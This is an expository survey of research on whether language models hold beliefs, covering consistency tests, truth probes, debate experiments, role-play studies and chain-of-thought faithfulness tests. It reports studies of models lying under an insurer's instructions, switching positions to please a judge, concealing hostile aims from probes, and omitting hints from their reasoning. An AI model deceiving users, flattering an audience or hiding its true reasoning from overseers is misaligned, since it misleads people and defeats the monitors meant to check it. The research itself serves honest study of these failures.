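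A model may state a fact correctly every time without holding a robust belief in it. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that a robust belief fits into a structure of related beliefs. It takes facts that a model stated correctly in all 30 of its answers, then asks the model related questions, ten times each, to see whether the answers are consistent. Someone who knows that Paris is the capital of France should also know which country's government sits there, but a model that has only memorised the sentence may not.

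Some models avoid giving a stance. Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, warn that reliably eliciting a model's positions is harder than it first appears. If Claude declines to give an opinion on abortion, for example, this may show only that Anthropic successfully trained it to decline.

*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) uses neutral questions to measure lying. Researchers first find out what a model answers under neutral conditions, including whether its answers to related questions are consistent, and then compare this with what it states under pressure to say something else. Suppose a model has read a report on the driver's accident and consistently answers that the road was wet. An insurance company then instructs it to discourage claims, and a claimant asks about the road. There are four possibilities:

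| Neutral answer | Answer to the claimant | The road was | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet | Wet | Wet | Honest and accurate |
| Wet | Wet | Dry | Honest but mistaken |
| Wet | Dry | Wet | A lie, and false |
| Wet | Dry | Dry | A lie that happens to be true |

This works only if the model's answer to the claimant is a sincere assertion, not an argument the claimant asked for, and if the neutral answers express a belief. *The MASK Benchmark* acknowledges that people dispute whether models have beliefs. Its evidence that they do includes the finding that larger models pass the consistency checks more often. That fits Smolin and Wilder's result, though a larger model might just be better at giving consistent answers, whether or not it believes them.

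### Truth probes

A truth probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to separate true statements from false ones. Sturgeon and colleagues train theirs as follows:

1. They take 800 true and 800 false statements, on matters where the answer is known.
2. They give each statement to the model and record its activations at the end of the statement, at a particular layer.
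3. They fit a set of weights, one for each activation, so that the weighted total tends to be high for true statements and low for false ones.
4. They choose which layer to use partly by testing probes on a kind of statement left out of the training.
5. They apply the probe to new statements, and rescale the scores so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1.

The probe estimates the probability that a statement is true as 1/(1 + e^−(*w*·*h* + *b*)), where *h* is the list of activations, *w* the list of weights and *b* a constant. The probe's only input is the activations, so if it classifies new statements accurately, the activations must contain some information that correlates with truth.

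That information might not be the model's opinion of whether the statement is true. People supply the labels in the first step, and the weights are whatever best reproduces those labels. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track how coherent a statement is, or how likely it is to appear in text. "Paris is the capital of France" is true, but it also appears far more often than "Lyon is the capital of France". To separate truth from likelihood, researchers need examples of common misconceptions and of truths that people rarely write down.

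Early work shows how easily probes for a model's beliefs can fail. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell reported probes that classified statements very accurately, but their statements contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after they trained the probes on other negated sentences. A probe that ignored the word "not" would give a statement and its negation the same label, so it would get one of the two right and score 50%. In 2022, Burns and colleagues had tried to avoid human labels by searching for a coherent representation, but Herrmann and Levinstein found that method fragile too.

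Marks and Tegmark then looked for representations that still worked for negations and other logical combinations. They also tested whether the model used the supposed truth representation, by altering it and checking whether the model became worse at judging statements true or false. This is better evidence of belief than accuracy alone. But a model that relies on a representation when someone asks "true or false?" may not rely on it when writing an essay. Herrmann and Levinstein thought that nobody yet had a comprehensive test.

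### Standing by a claim and using it

A person who believes something usually keeps believing it when someone looks doubtful, and she uses it when she thinks about other things. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) test models for both in *Believe It or Not*. They implant a false fact in a model and then measure belief depth, which has three parts: how far the model applies the fact in related contexts, such as rough estimates several logical steps away; how well it maintains the fact under challenge and its own scrutiny; and how closely its representation of the fact resembles its representations of things it really knows, according to probes.

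Sturgeon and colleagues found that training a model on artificial documents about a false claim often implanted the belief deeply, while stating the claim in the prompt did not. The training didn't always work, and implanted beliefs that contradicted basic knowledge of the world remained brittle.

Sturgeon and colleagues adapted two of the tests. In one, they inserted a claim into the conversation as though the model had made it, replied "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and had another model judge whether the first model stood by the claim. In the other, they asked a question whose answer depends on the claim. For example, if a model has supposedly come to believe that the streets are wet, one could ask it how long a car will take to stop.

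Both tests can mislead. A sensible person might drop a true belief on hearing that many experts disagree, and a stubborn advocate would keep defending a false one. A model might also fail a reasoning question because it is bad at the reasoning. *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models on the Logical Conversation Process* (Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues) makes a similar point about consistency tests that use problems with right answers, where a model's score depends partly on its ability to solve the problems.

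Kabir, Esterling and Dong (2025), in *Do Words Reflect Beliefs?*, turned to challenges after other methods had failed. They told left-leaning and right-leaning models to answer economic questions as a left-winger or a right-winger would, then asked GPT-4o, another language model, to judge from the answers which models were pretending. GPT-4o usually judged the pretenders to be genuine. It recognised the pretence only about 9% of the time when left-leaning models played right-wingers, and about 12% when right-leaning models played left-wingers. An "honesty" score calculated from the models' activations did not reliably identify the pretenders either.

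The labels were part of the trouble. Kabir and colleagues had counted a left-leaning model as pretending whenever it played a right-winger, but such a model may hold right-leaning positions on some topics. So they tested each topic separately. They gave 12 models 19 economic statements, first alone and then with an argument for or against, and called a position genuine if the model kept to it. In a later version of the paper, they call such positions "stable" instead of "true", which is more accurate because a model that changes its answer after reading a strong counterargument may have believed the first answer and been persuaded.

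Stability varied greatly by topic. One small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, had an average stability score of 0.46 out of 1, but scored close to 1 on about a quarter of the statements. Stability also predicted how positions responded to further training. When Kabir and colleagues trained some of the models further on right-wing material, about 60% of unstable positions became stable right-wing ones, while stable left-wing positions changed sides much less often. This suggests that the test measured something lasting in the models, whether or not it counts as belief.

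Those models were small or already old, but newer ones also vary. *Who Flips?* tested seven frontier models by giving them a coherent argument for a wrong option after they had answered a multiple-choice question correctly. Depending on the model, they switched answers between 17.5% and 97.3% of the time. If a model must stand by an answer to believe it, some of these models believed few of the correct answers they had given.

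### Where the measures disagree

Kabir and colleagues compared challenging models with questioning them repeatedly. They asked models about the same statement roughly 20 times, grouped the answers by meaning and measured how much they varied. When a model gave varied answers about whether protectionism is sometimes necessary, its position was usually unstable under challenge too. But varied answers were an imperfect sign of instability. For a randomly chosen pair of positions, one unstable and one stable, the unstable one had the more varied answers between 54% and 78% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% by chance. So a model that gives the same answer all 20 times may still abandon it when first challenged.

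Probes and behaviour can also give conflicting evidence of belief. Sturgeon and colleagues found two kinds of training that made a model defend false claims about equally often, but one moved its probe scores less than half as far as the other. If belief is a pattern of behaviour, the two models believed the claims about equally. Herrmann and Levinstein would want to know whether the models were using the representation the probe had found.

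A model's context may explain some of these disagreements. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes experiments in which researchers added statements to a model's context and counted how many claims it then retracted. The subject of the added statements mattered more than their number. Challenging a model or asking it to play a lawyer also adds to its context.

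Suppose a model keeps answering that the streets are wet when questioned, then immediately recommends canvas shoes for a walk. If a person did this, it would be evidence that they didn't believe the streets were wet or had forgotten. With a model, it's also possible that it was playing a different character each time and that each answer fit the character.

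## Can a model's argument show whether it holds the position it defends?

A user who asks a language model to argue one side of a case sees the argument, but usually not the answer the model would have given to a neutral question. Researchers can collect both and compare them. Carro and colleagues did this by asking models questions neutrally, then having them debate the same questions. Sturgeon and colleagues had models play historical figures and used truth probes on the models' activations to check whether the probes began to classify the figures' false beliefs as true.

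### Neutral answers and debates

Carro and colleagues took 250 of their 300 questions from collections of moral scenarios and the other 50 from a set of opinion questions, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. In one scenario, a scientist realises that the military will probably use her invention for mass destruction and must decide whether to keep working on it. Other scenarios involve a clearer choice, such as whether a judge should take a large bribe to let a defendant go.

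The four models were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, all since overtaken by newer models. In answering the neutral question, each model had to take a clear stance in no more than 50 words. Carro and colleagues held debates only on the 145 questions that all four had answered consistently. The models' answers varied very little, averaging between 0.01 and 0.02 on a measure that runs from 0, for the same answer every time, to about 1.1. But a model with no view would also have had to take a stance, and might have taken the same one each time. Carro and colleagues call their method relatively weak.

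The models then debated the questions in pairs, and a fifth model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, decided which stance was right. Each debater had three turns of about 200 words. In simultaneous debates, neither debater saw the other's argument from the same round, and each pair debated every question twice so that both models argued both sides. In sequential debates, the second debater could read the first one's latest argument before replying. Carro and colleagues also ran consultancies with the same judge.

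### Choosing a side to suit the judge

Before each sequential debate or consultancy, one model chose which side to defend. Carro and colleagues told it that its goal was to convince the judge, and described a judge who would probably disagree with the model's prior belief. In their example, a model had put doing one's duty ahead of retribution, and they described the judge as a vindictive person who leaned towards vigilante justice.

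The models often abandoned their neutral answer and chose the side that suited the judge described to them. When Carro and colleagues asked the same question without describing the judge, the models rarely departed from their neutral answers, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Claude and Gemini switched more often in consultancies, where they had no opponent, while the two OpenAI models switched more often in debates. The real judge had no such personality and was instructed to be objective, so a model that switched was adapting to an opinion the judge had not been given.

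This switching is weak evidence about how firmly the models held their views, even if a model believes only what it will stand by. Carro and colleagues point out that the models had another reason to switch, because they had been told to persuade. A lawyer with two possible lines of defence would also choose the one he thought the jury would accept, whichever he believed. The switching is better evidence that an arguer can choose a side for reasons that have little to do with belief.

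A model's argument can be much weaker evidence of what it thinks when the model knows which answer the judge favours. In a made-up example, an observer starts with a probability of 0.5 that a model thinks the answer to a question is yes. Suppose that a model which knows nothing about the judge argues for its own view 95% of the time. If it argues for yes, the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.05 = 19, which raises the observer's probability to 0.95. Now suppose the model has read that the judge favours yes, and that it argues for yes 98% of the time if it thinks yes and 60% of the time if it thinks no. The likelihood ratio falls to 0.98/0.60, or about 1.6, and an argument for yes raises the probability only to 0.62.

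If the model argued for no in front of the same judge, the observer would learn much more. Only 2% of models that think yes would do this, compared with 40% of those that think no, so a model that thinks no is 20 times as likely to do so. Carro and colleagues described only judges who disagreed with the model, so they didn't measure how often a model keeps its view when the judge seems to share it. Whatever the exact figures, a reader can infer more from a model's chosen position if the model didn't know what its audience wanted to hear, or knew and argued the opposite.

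### Which arguments persuaded the judge

Carro and colleagues measured persuasiveness with Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. A debater's rating goes up when it wins more often than the ratings predict. If two debaters have ratings *E*₁ and *E*₂, the predicted probability that the first wins is 1/(1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400)). Debaters with equal ratings each win half the time, and a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. In simultaneous debates, o3 had the highest rating, at 110.7, followed by Claude Sonnet 4 at 12.9, GPT-4o at −35.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash at −88.3.

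Carro and colleagues then treated each model as two competitors, one that argued for the model's prior belief and one that argued against it. All four models had higher ratings when they argued for their prior beliefs. In sequential debates, the difference was fairly small for o3 and Gemini and large for GPT-4o, while Claude rated almost as high as o3 when both argued for their prior beliefs. Consultants also won more often with a position that matched their prior belief, whether they chose the position or were assigned it.

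Carro and colleagues conclude that their results support the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. A natural explanation for the results is that a model argues better for what it believes, but the models may instead have believed whatever was easier to defend or whatever this judge already favoured.

The structure of a debate makes these explanations hard to separate. Suppose Claude argues for yes and o3 argues for no. Claude's position matches its prior belief and o3's doesn't only if both models believe yes. If they disagree, either both are defending what they believe or both are defending what they don't. So whenever only one debater's position matched its belief, that debater was defending the side both models favoured, and its wins could be due to the side itself. Swapping sides makes the comparison between Claude and o3 fair but doesn't solve this problem, because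 o3 then defends yes and becomes the debater whose position matches its belief.

The models probably agreed on many questions. When Carro and colleagues grouped the scenarios by the values in conflict, they found, for example, that the models consistently put obeying the law ahead of keeping a promise. Probably none of the models recommended taking the bribe, either. Arguing for taking it is harder than arguing against it, whatever the debater believes.

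The judge's decisions also suggest that the side being defended mattered a great deal. Even with different models arguing, the judge chose the same stance on a question in an average of 77.7% of consultancies, 85.9% of sequential debates and 84.5% of simultaneous debates. For the numbers of judgements involved, a judge choosing at random would average about 64%, 61% and 58%, because one side would usually get slightly more decisions by luck. Carro and colleagues infer that the judge's prior beliefs probably played a substantial role.

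Suppose a judge has a favourite side on every question and picks it 85% of the time, no matter who argues for it. Two debaters share a view on every question, and the judge favours that view on 80% of them. The debater defending the view they share will win 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 71% of the time, a lead of about 155 Elo points. It has this lead even though neither debater argues better for what it believes than for what it doesn't.

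To rule this out, Carro and colleagues would have needed to ask the judge for its own view before the debates, or to analyse the questions on which the debaters disagreed. Their appendices contain neither comparison, and they list measuring the judge's prior beliefs as future work. For the second comparison, suppose Claude thinks yes, Gemini thinks no, and each argues both sides against GPT-4o. If Claude wins 60% of the time with yes and 50% with no, yes might just be the easier side. But if Gemini wins 45% with yes and 50% with no, each has done better with its own view, and one side being easier can't explain both results. Without a comparison like this, the higher ratings are only weak evidence that a model's belief improves its arguments.

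### Which arguments looked better

Carro and colleagues also asked GPT-5-chat, another OpenAI model, to compare pairs of arguments without telling it who had won. In each pair, the same model had argued both sides of a question, once for its prior belief and once against it. GPT-5-chat didn't know which was which. It preferred the arguments against the model's prior belief for relevance, clarity and use of evidence, and all three preferences were highly statistically significant.

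This is the opposite of what the debates would suggest if a model simply argued better for what it believed. Carro and colleagues mention research finding that people find lying mentally demanding and often tell longer, more elaborate stories when they lie, but they say it is unclear whether this applies to language models. A simpler possibility is that the unpopular side of a question needs more support. For example, the claim that a judge should take a bribe needs more support than the claim that he should refuse it. An argument for the unpopular side would then contain more evidence even if its author believed that side.

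The two results are compatible because GPT-5-chat judged the qualities of individual arguments, while Claude 3.5 Haiku decided which stance was right, and a judge can rate an argument highly but still reject its stance. If mismatched arguments were clearer and better supported but still lost more often, this further suggests that Claude 3.5 Haiku's decisions depended partly on which side an argument took. Alternatively, the two models may judge arguments by different standards.

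These findings make an argument's quality a poor guide to belief. In the earlier example of a law student assigned a side, a strong argument had a likelihood ratio of 1.2 because believers were assumed to write strong arguments more often than nonbelievers. If GPT-5-chat's preferences measure strength, the ratio for these models would be below 1, and a clear, well-supported essay would be slight evidence that the model had given the opposite answer when asked neutrally.

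### Judging a single argument

Even a reliable difference between two groups of arguments may reveal little about any single argument. In GPT-5-chat's fourth comparison, Carro and colleagues asked which of two arguments was less attacking. GPT-5-chat picked the mismatched one 46.38% of the time, and so the matched one 53.62%. Three pairs for each of four models on 145 questions would make 1,740 pairs. Chance would rarely produce a gap this large across that many pairs (p = 0.0027), so the difference is probably real.

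But an observer who had both arguments and guessed that the model believed the less attacking one would be right only about 54% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.5362/0.4638, or about 1.16. A user normally has only one argument and nothing to compare it with, so he would probably do even worse.

Differences between models could also hide the effect of belief. The overall ratings of o3 and Gemini differed by 199 points, so a win would give an observer some evidence about which model wrote the argument as well as about what that model believed. The second debater in a sequential debate also won significantly more than half the time in five of the six pairings. To infer belief from a win, an observer would need to know the model, the opponent, the speaking order and the judge.

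Carro and colleagues did not try to classify individual arguments. A fair test would train a classifier on some questions and test it on others, using arguments for both sides of each question and authors who believed each side. Otherwise the classifier might only learn which opinions are common. Anyone who could run this test could also ask the model a neutral question, which would be far easier. A classifier would be useful mainly when the model is no longer available or its neutral answers can't be trusted. In the second case, researchers would have trouble checking whether the classifier was right.

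### Playing historical figures

The text of an argument reveals little about what a model believes, but the model's activations might reveal more. Sturgeon and colleagues tested this with 15 roles. Ten were real people, including Charles Darwin, Marie Curie, Thucydides and Richard Nixon, and five were types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each role, they collected 120 false statements that the figure would have believed, such as Darwin's belief that light waves travel through a substance called the luminiferous aether. They compared these with 120 false statements on similar topics that the figure would have rejected. Because all the statements are false, a difference in activations between the two sets can't be due to whether the statements are true.

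Sturgeon and colleagues mainly used Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta released in 2024, and gave it roles in several ways. The simplest was a prompt that described the figure's life, style and knowledge. They also trained versions of the model on 300 answers another model wrote in character. A more thorough method, called character training, starts with a short description of a figure's voice and outlook. A second model writes answers that follow the description, and researchers train the first model to prefer those answers to its own out-of-character ones. They then train it further on self-descriptions it has written as the figure.

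For comparison, they studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. After they trained a Llama model on bad medical advice, it gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to 6% of a set of general questions, up from none before the training.

The table shows how far each kind of training moved the truth-probe scores of false statements, on a scale from 0 (false) to 1 (true). It also shows how often the model stood by a false claim when challenged, and how often it reasoned from the claim afterwards.

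| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Change in probe score | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-character answers | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Character training | 0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Bad medical advice (emergent misalignment) | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The model trained on in-character answers played its role convincingly, answering as the figure 98.4% of the time when asked about its name, birthplace and work. But it usually gave up the figure's false beliefs when challenged, often without leaving the role. It defended the figure's true beliefs 64.9% of the time, so it didn't simply give in to every challenge. For falsehoods the figure would have rejected, the rate was only 0.5%. An observer who heard the model, playing Darwin, assert that the aether carries light would have had little reason to think that it treated the claim as true.

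Besides defending the figures' false beliefs, models given character training denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that such a model has begun to take on a worldview as well as a role.

The three probe figures are less comparable than they look. The medical-advice model had no historical figure to play, so its 0.28 comes from denials of historical atrocities and praise for the people who committed them. Its 56% defence rate covers a wider range of claims, including ordinary factual errors whose probe scores hardly moved. Sturgeon and colleagues call the 0.124 a rise in one place, but elsewhere describe it as the difference in probe scores between falsehoods the historical figure believed and falsehoods that person would have rejected. They measured it at layer 30, where their original probe performed no better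 than chance on statements presented in a chat, though for character training they used probes retrained on each new model. At layer 56, where the original probe did work in chats, the corresponding difference was 0.201.

The ranking is more reliable than the exact figures. Sturgeon and colleagues also trained models to play the mathematician Ada Lovelace, using the same method and number of examples as for the medical-advice models. After training on 7,049 examples, Llama defended Lovelace's false beliefs only 3.3% of the time, while the medical-advice version defended its false claims 45.8% of the time. The amount of training therefore doesn't explain the difference, though the kind of claim might.

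Probe scores also weakly predicted which individual statements a model would defend. The models trained on in-character answers defended statements scoring one standard deviation below the average about 7% of the time, and those scoring one standard deviation above it 27% of the time (a correlation of 0.21). When challenged, a model would probably abandon even a statement with a fairly high score, so an observer with access to the activations would still often misjudge a single claim.

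### The effect of a prompt

Users normally give a model a role or an assignment through a prompt, without training it. Sturgeon and colleagues describe the effect of this as shallow, but it wasn't zero. When a prompt described a figure, Llama identified itself as that figure every time. The probe scores of both true and false statements generally fell, but those of the figure's false beliefs fell least. At layer 56, the change in score differed by 0.86 between these beliefs and falsehoods the figure would have rejected, and the difference was in the same direction for all 15 figures. These are raw scores, so they can't be compared with the 0.05 or 0.28 in the table. The figure's false beliefs still looked false to the probe, but less so than they would have if the prompt had affected all falsehoods alike.

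Some of this effect may depend little on the particular person. In a related experiment, Sturgeon and colleagues replaced the description with 32 facts from the figure's life, given as questions and answers, and found a gap of 0.88. Facts from other figures' lives produced a gap of 0.67, and general encyclopedia-style facts produced one of 0.33. Putting almost any historical biography in the context seems to make the probe score old beliefs as somewhat less false.

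Llama also seems to distinguish what is true from what a figure would accept. Sturgeon and colleagues trained a second classifier to separate falsehoods the figures believed from those they would have rejected, and it was right 95.2% of the time. The pattern it used was almost unrelated to the one the truth probe used. Keeping the two separate would let a model write what Darwin would say without treating it as true.

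But playing a figure differs from arguing for a side. A prompt to be Darwin specifies the speaker and leaves the model to work out what he believed, whereas a request to argue that the streets are wet specifies only the conclusion. The model can write that essay as the same helpful assistant that would answer a neutral question, just as a lawyer can argue for a client without pretending to be him. Sturgeon and colleagues also measured their probe scores on single sentences, not on arguments the model was writing. Their results make it plausible that an assigned essay leaves a model's representation of the facts mostly unchanged, but they don't test this.

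### Probing a model during an argument

The closest test so far is by Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), who examined whether a probe for factual answers keeps working as a conversation goes on, in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They gave Google's Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions with both answers, and trained the probe on the model's activations as it processed each answer. At first, if a user announced that it was "opposite day" and gave a couple of examples, false answers began to score higher than true ones. Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day examples to the training data, so that the probe would have to rely on something more stable than which answer the context called for.

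They then gave Gemma a script in which two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious. As Gemma took each part in turn, they tested it with questions such as whether it has subjective experiences. For each question, they subtracted the probe's score for the non-factual answer from its score for the factual one, then added up the differences. The total is positive when the probe scores the factual answers higher overall and negative when it scores them lower. After a few turns, the total swung back and forth depending on which side Gemma was playing.

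If this happens in arguments generally, a probe of this kind can't separate what a model believes from the side it is defending, because the reading changes with the side. Lampinen and colleagues attribute the swings to role-play rather than to repeated changes in Gemma's beliefs, partly because similar swings occurred when Gemma processed a conversation that another model had written. Gemma hadn't written the argument about consciousness either.

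The result seems to conflict with Sturgeon and colleagues' finding that falsehoods still look false when a model is prompted to play a role. One likely reason is that most of the statements Sturgeon and colleagues used were about settled matters. Whether a language model is conscious is a contested question about the model itself, and Gemma may never have had a settled view for the role to hide. In two other long conversations, one about consciousness and one about chakras, the probe's readings reversed for the topic of the conversation but stayed roughly the same for basic scientific facts. Sturgeon and colleagues also took their readings at the end of a statement supplied by the user, whereas Lampinen and colleagues took theirs while Gemma processed an answer as its own.

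The prompt's content probably matters too. Slocum and colleagues found that when a prompt presented a false claim as fact, a standard truth probe tended to place the claim closer to known truths than to known falsehoods. An assignment to argue for a conclusion has to state that conclusion, whereas a description of Darwin doesn't have to mention the aether. But Lampinen and colleagues found much smaller changes after Gemma's context included a story that was plainly science fiction. An essay openly requested as an exercise may be more like that story than like the argument between two models. Nobody seems to have compared these cases directly, and Lampinen and colleagues tested only a small number of conversations.

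A probe may also respond to whether a model is obeying its instructions. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 answers from three models, half given as an ordinary assistant and half in roles such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Unlike Sturgeon and colleagues, they had the models produce the false statements themselves. Many of the eight existing probes they tested failed to flag the falsehoods, especially when true and false answers were both given under the same role's instructions.

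To find out why, they tested the probes on cases where truth and some other property favored different answers. In one, the prompt asked for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the probe compared a correct answer in round brackets with a wrong answer in square ones. A probe that had learned to detect compliance with instructions would score the wrong answer higher. Other tests involved the likelihood of the answer and the private beliefs of a character. Every existing probe failed at least one test. A model that writes an essay for an assigned side is complying with its instructions, so a probe that detects compliance instead of truth could mark the essay as honest regardless of what the model had said when asked neutrally.

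Von Klinski and colleagues measure truth against what they call the default belief, the stance the ordinary assistant takes consistently when it has no incentive to lie. They count a statement as a lie if it contradicts this stance, even if the user asked the model to play a role. This is broader than the usual meaning, since an actor isn't lying to an audience that knows he is acting, but they chose it because a false statement can mislead a user whatever the reason. They also trained a new probe on elementary facts, including cases where answering truthfully meant breaking an instruction, and it did best overall on their tests. The probe is a promising way to separate a model's default answer from its role, but so far they have tested it on questions with known answers, while people more often want arguments about unsettled questions.

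Detecting deliberate lies is a related problem, and how well it works depends on how the model came to lie. *Did you lie?* (2026) tested four detectors on 31 models that had been told to lie, and found that they generally worked better on more capable models. The detectors transferred poorly to 13 models that had learned to lie through training, and whose hidden beliefs the researchers had checked in the models' written reasoning. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) compared a model that concealed its hostile aims with one that rationalised them. A probe for deceptive intent flagged the first model 96% of the time, the second 21%, and the honest original model 33%. A probe for concealment may therefore miss a model that argues for a harmful position without concealing anything.

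## Do the reasons given show how the conclusion was reached?

Someone who believes a conclusion and argues for it honestly may not have reached it through the argument she gives. Lehrer's lawyer, for example, reached his through fortune-telling cards. Psychologists have tested whether this happens in ordinary people by tricking them about their own answers and arguments. AI researchers have run similar tests on language models, many of which write out their reasoning before they answer.

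### People who reject their own arguments

In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2015), Trouche, Johansson and colleagues had people judge their own arguments without knowing the arguments were theirs. In the first experiment, 237 people in the United States worked through five logic problems online, choosing one of five conclusions for each and explaining their choice. They then saw the problems again, with a reminder of their own answer and a different answer and explanation from another participant, and could change their minds.

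On one problem, the researchers switched the two answers. A participant who had chosen conclusion A read that she had chosen B and that a stranger had chosen A. The stranger's reasons were the ones she had written herself a few minutes earlier. The answer the researchers attributed to her was the valid one if she had been wrong, and the most common wrong one if she had been right.

When the researchers explained the trick afterwards, 53% of participants said they had noticed it, though only about a third of these could say which problem it was. Among those who hadn't noticed, 56% rejected their own argument and kept the answer they thought was theirs. They rejected 66% of their arguments for wrong answers and 41% of those for right ones. Some may have been reluctant to change an answer, but reluctance alone would have made them reject good and bad arguments equally often.

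*The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, a Discover article about the experiments, suggests that the people who missed the trick may not have been paying much attention to the problems or to their own answers, since those who noticed it tended to be better at the problems. This limits how far the result applies to careful arguers. But inattention doesn't explain why the same people became better at telling good arguments from bad when they thought a stranger had written them.

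A second experiment, with 174 people, was more informative about where the arguments came from. Participants gave a quick, intuitive answer, then wrote an argument for it and could change their answer. Only 23 changed it, and 141 kept it. They abandoned 17% of wrong answers and 13% of right ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When Trouche and colleagues later presented the arguments as a stranger's, participants who didn't notice that the arguments were their own rejected 69% of those for wrong answers and 43% of those for right ones.

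So most of these people had their answer before they wrote the argument, and writing it did little to test the answer. The argument could still describe their thinking accurately, because a person can grasp reasons in a moment even if they take three lines to write down.

### Defending the opposite answer

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) went further in *Lifting the Veil of Morality* and got people to explain answers they had never given. They asked 160 people walking through a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements on a scale from 1 to 9. About half rated general principles, and the rest rated current controversies in Sweden, such as whether the government should monitor email to combat terrorism.

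The researchers then asked each participant to read three of the answers aloud and explain them. Two of the three statements now meant the opposite of what the participant had rated. When the participant turned the page, a slip of paper with the original statements stuck to the back of the clipboard, uncovering the reversed versions. The ratings stayed the same, so someone who had strongly agreed with forbidding email surveillance now appeared to agree strongly with permitting it.

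Participants corrected a little under half of the reversed answers, usually thinking they had misread the question, and 69% of participants missed at least one. Hall and colleagues gave transcripts of these people's explanations to three raters who didn't know the original answers. By the raters' unanimous judgment, 53% of participants had argued for the opposite of their original view at least once. The raters' estimates also matched the reversed ratings at least as well as they matched unaltered ones (correlations of 0.71 and 0.59). A listener would therefore have had little chance of telling from the arguments which answers were genuine.

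A participant's reasons for permitting surveillance can't explain why she had earlier agreed with forbidding it. But she may have been sincere. She may have read what she took to be her own answer, wondered why she had given it, and found reasons that convinced her. In that case, the reasons would explain her new view but not her original answer.

One objection is that participants had no firm attitudes to begin with. Hall and colleagues were reluctant to accept this, because it would mean that about half the Swedish population had no articulate views on the most prominent moral issues of the day. The study excluded neutral ratings, and participants missed 31.4% of reversals even when they had chosen 1 or 9, the ends of the scale. People who said they held strong moral opinions in general were no better at noticing reversals, but people did notice more often when their rating of the particular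 statement was more extreme.

*How Stable are Moral Judgments?* gives another reason to doubt that a single rating records a firm attitude. It followed people's ratings of the same moral scenarios over several rounds. Only about a sixth of the shifts in ratings came from people who said thought or discussion had changed their minds, so most shifts happened without reasons the person could report. If the ratings in the park were equally unstable, Hall and colleagues didn't reverse many deep convictions, but their participants still gave fluent reasons for attitudes they barely held. That would make fluent reasons even poorer evidence of how a person came to a view.

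Another possibility is that people who are asked for reasons aren't trying to report causes. *Stranger than Fiction* discusses an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which the position of several pairs of stockings affected which pair people chose. It describes three people who each come to believe, falsely, that the pair they chose was the brightest. Sylvia chose it because it looked brightest to her, so she gives her reason correctly even though she is wrong about the stockings. Roberto doesn't know what influenced him and makes up an explanation. Swati thinks she is being asked to justify her choice, so she looks for something good about the stockings instead of trying to remember why she picked them. All three could say that the stockings were the brightest, and an observer couldn't tell them apart from that answer alone.

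### What reasons are for

Swati's case would be close to normal under the argumentative theory of reasoning, which the cognitive scientists Mercier and Sperber proposed in 2011. The theory holds that people produce reasons mainly to justify themselves and persuade others, rather than to reach better conclusions on their own. Trouche and colleagues, who include Mercier, use it to explain their results. They argue that it often makes sense to open a discussion with a weak argument, because this saves effort and the other person's objections will show where it needs work. Listeners, however, should check arguments carefully to avoid being misled.

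If this is right, an observer should expect an argument to show what the arguer thinks will persuade people, which may not be what persuaded her. The argument could still be a good one. Mercier and Sperber (2019) repeat the old point that a competent audience will find a mathematical proof equally convincing whether it comes from a scoundrel or an honest person. They also describe an experiment in which people evaluated equally strong arguments from sources they trusted or distrusted, and the source didn't seem to affect their evaluations.

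A serious objection to the theory is that people also reason when there is nobody to persuade, and reach conclusions they had no prior inclination to believe. Few people who multiply 17 by 24 on paper sense beforehand that the answer is 408. They believe it because of the steps, so the steps show how they reached it. A defender of the theory can reply that an ability that evolved for arguing can also be useful in private. But then the theory explains only what reasoning is generally for, and an observer can't use it to tell whether a particular set of reasons came before or after its conclusion. To judge that, it helps to know whether the arguer could have reached the conclusion without those reasons.

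### Hints that a model doesn't mention

A chain of thought is the step-by-step reasoning a language model writes before it answers. This text becomes part of the model's context, so it can help the model work out the answer. It also looks like a record of how the model reached the answer, and many researchers treat it as one. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) examined 1,000 papers from the previous year that used chain of thought and found that 244 presented it as a way of interpreting a model. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects the process that actually led to the answer.

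An experiment on people resembles the standard test of faithfulness. *Obstacles to the spread of unintuitive beliefs* describes how Claidière and colleagues told participants the correct but surprising answer to a reasoning problem, and participants accepted it on the experimenters' authority. When the participants had to convince somebody else, none mentioned that an expert had told them the answer, and they made up bad arguments instead. They may have wanted to look clever or may not have seen the task as a request for their own reasons.

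To test a model in the same way, researchers:

1. Ask it a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask the question again with a hint that favours a different option. In an example from *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, the hint is that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A.
3. Check whether the model switches to the hinted option, and if so, whether its chain of thought mentions the hint.

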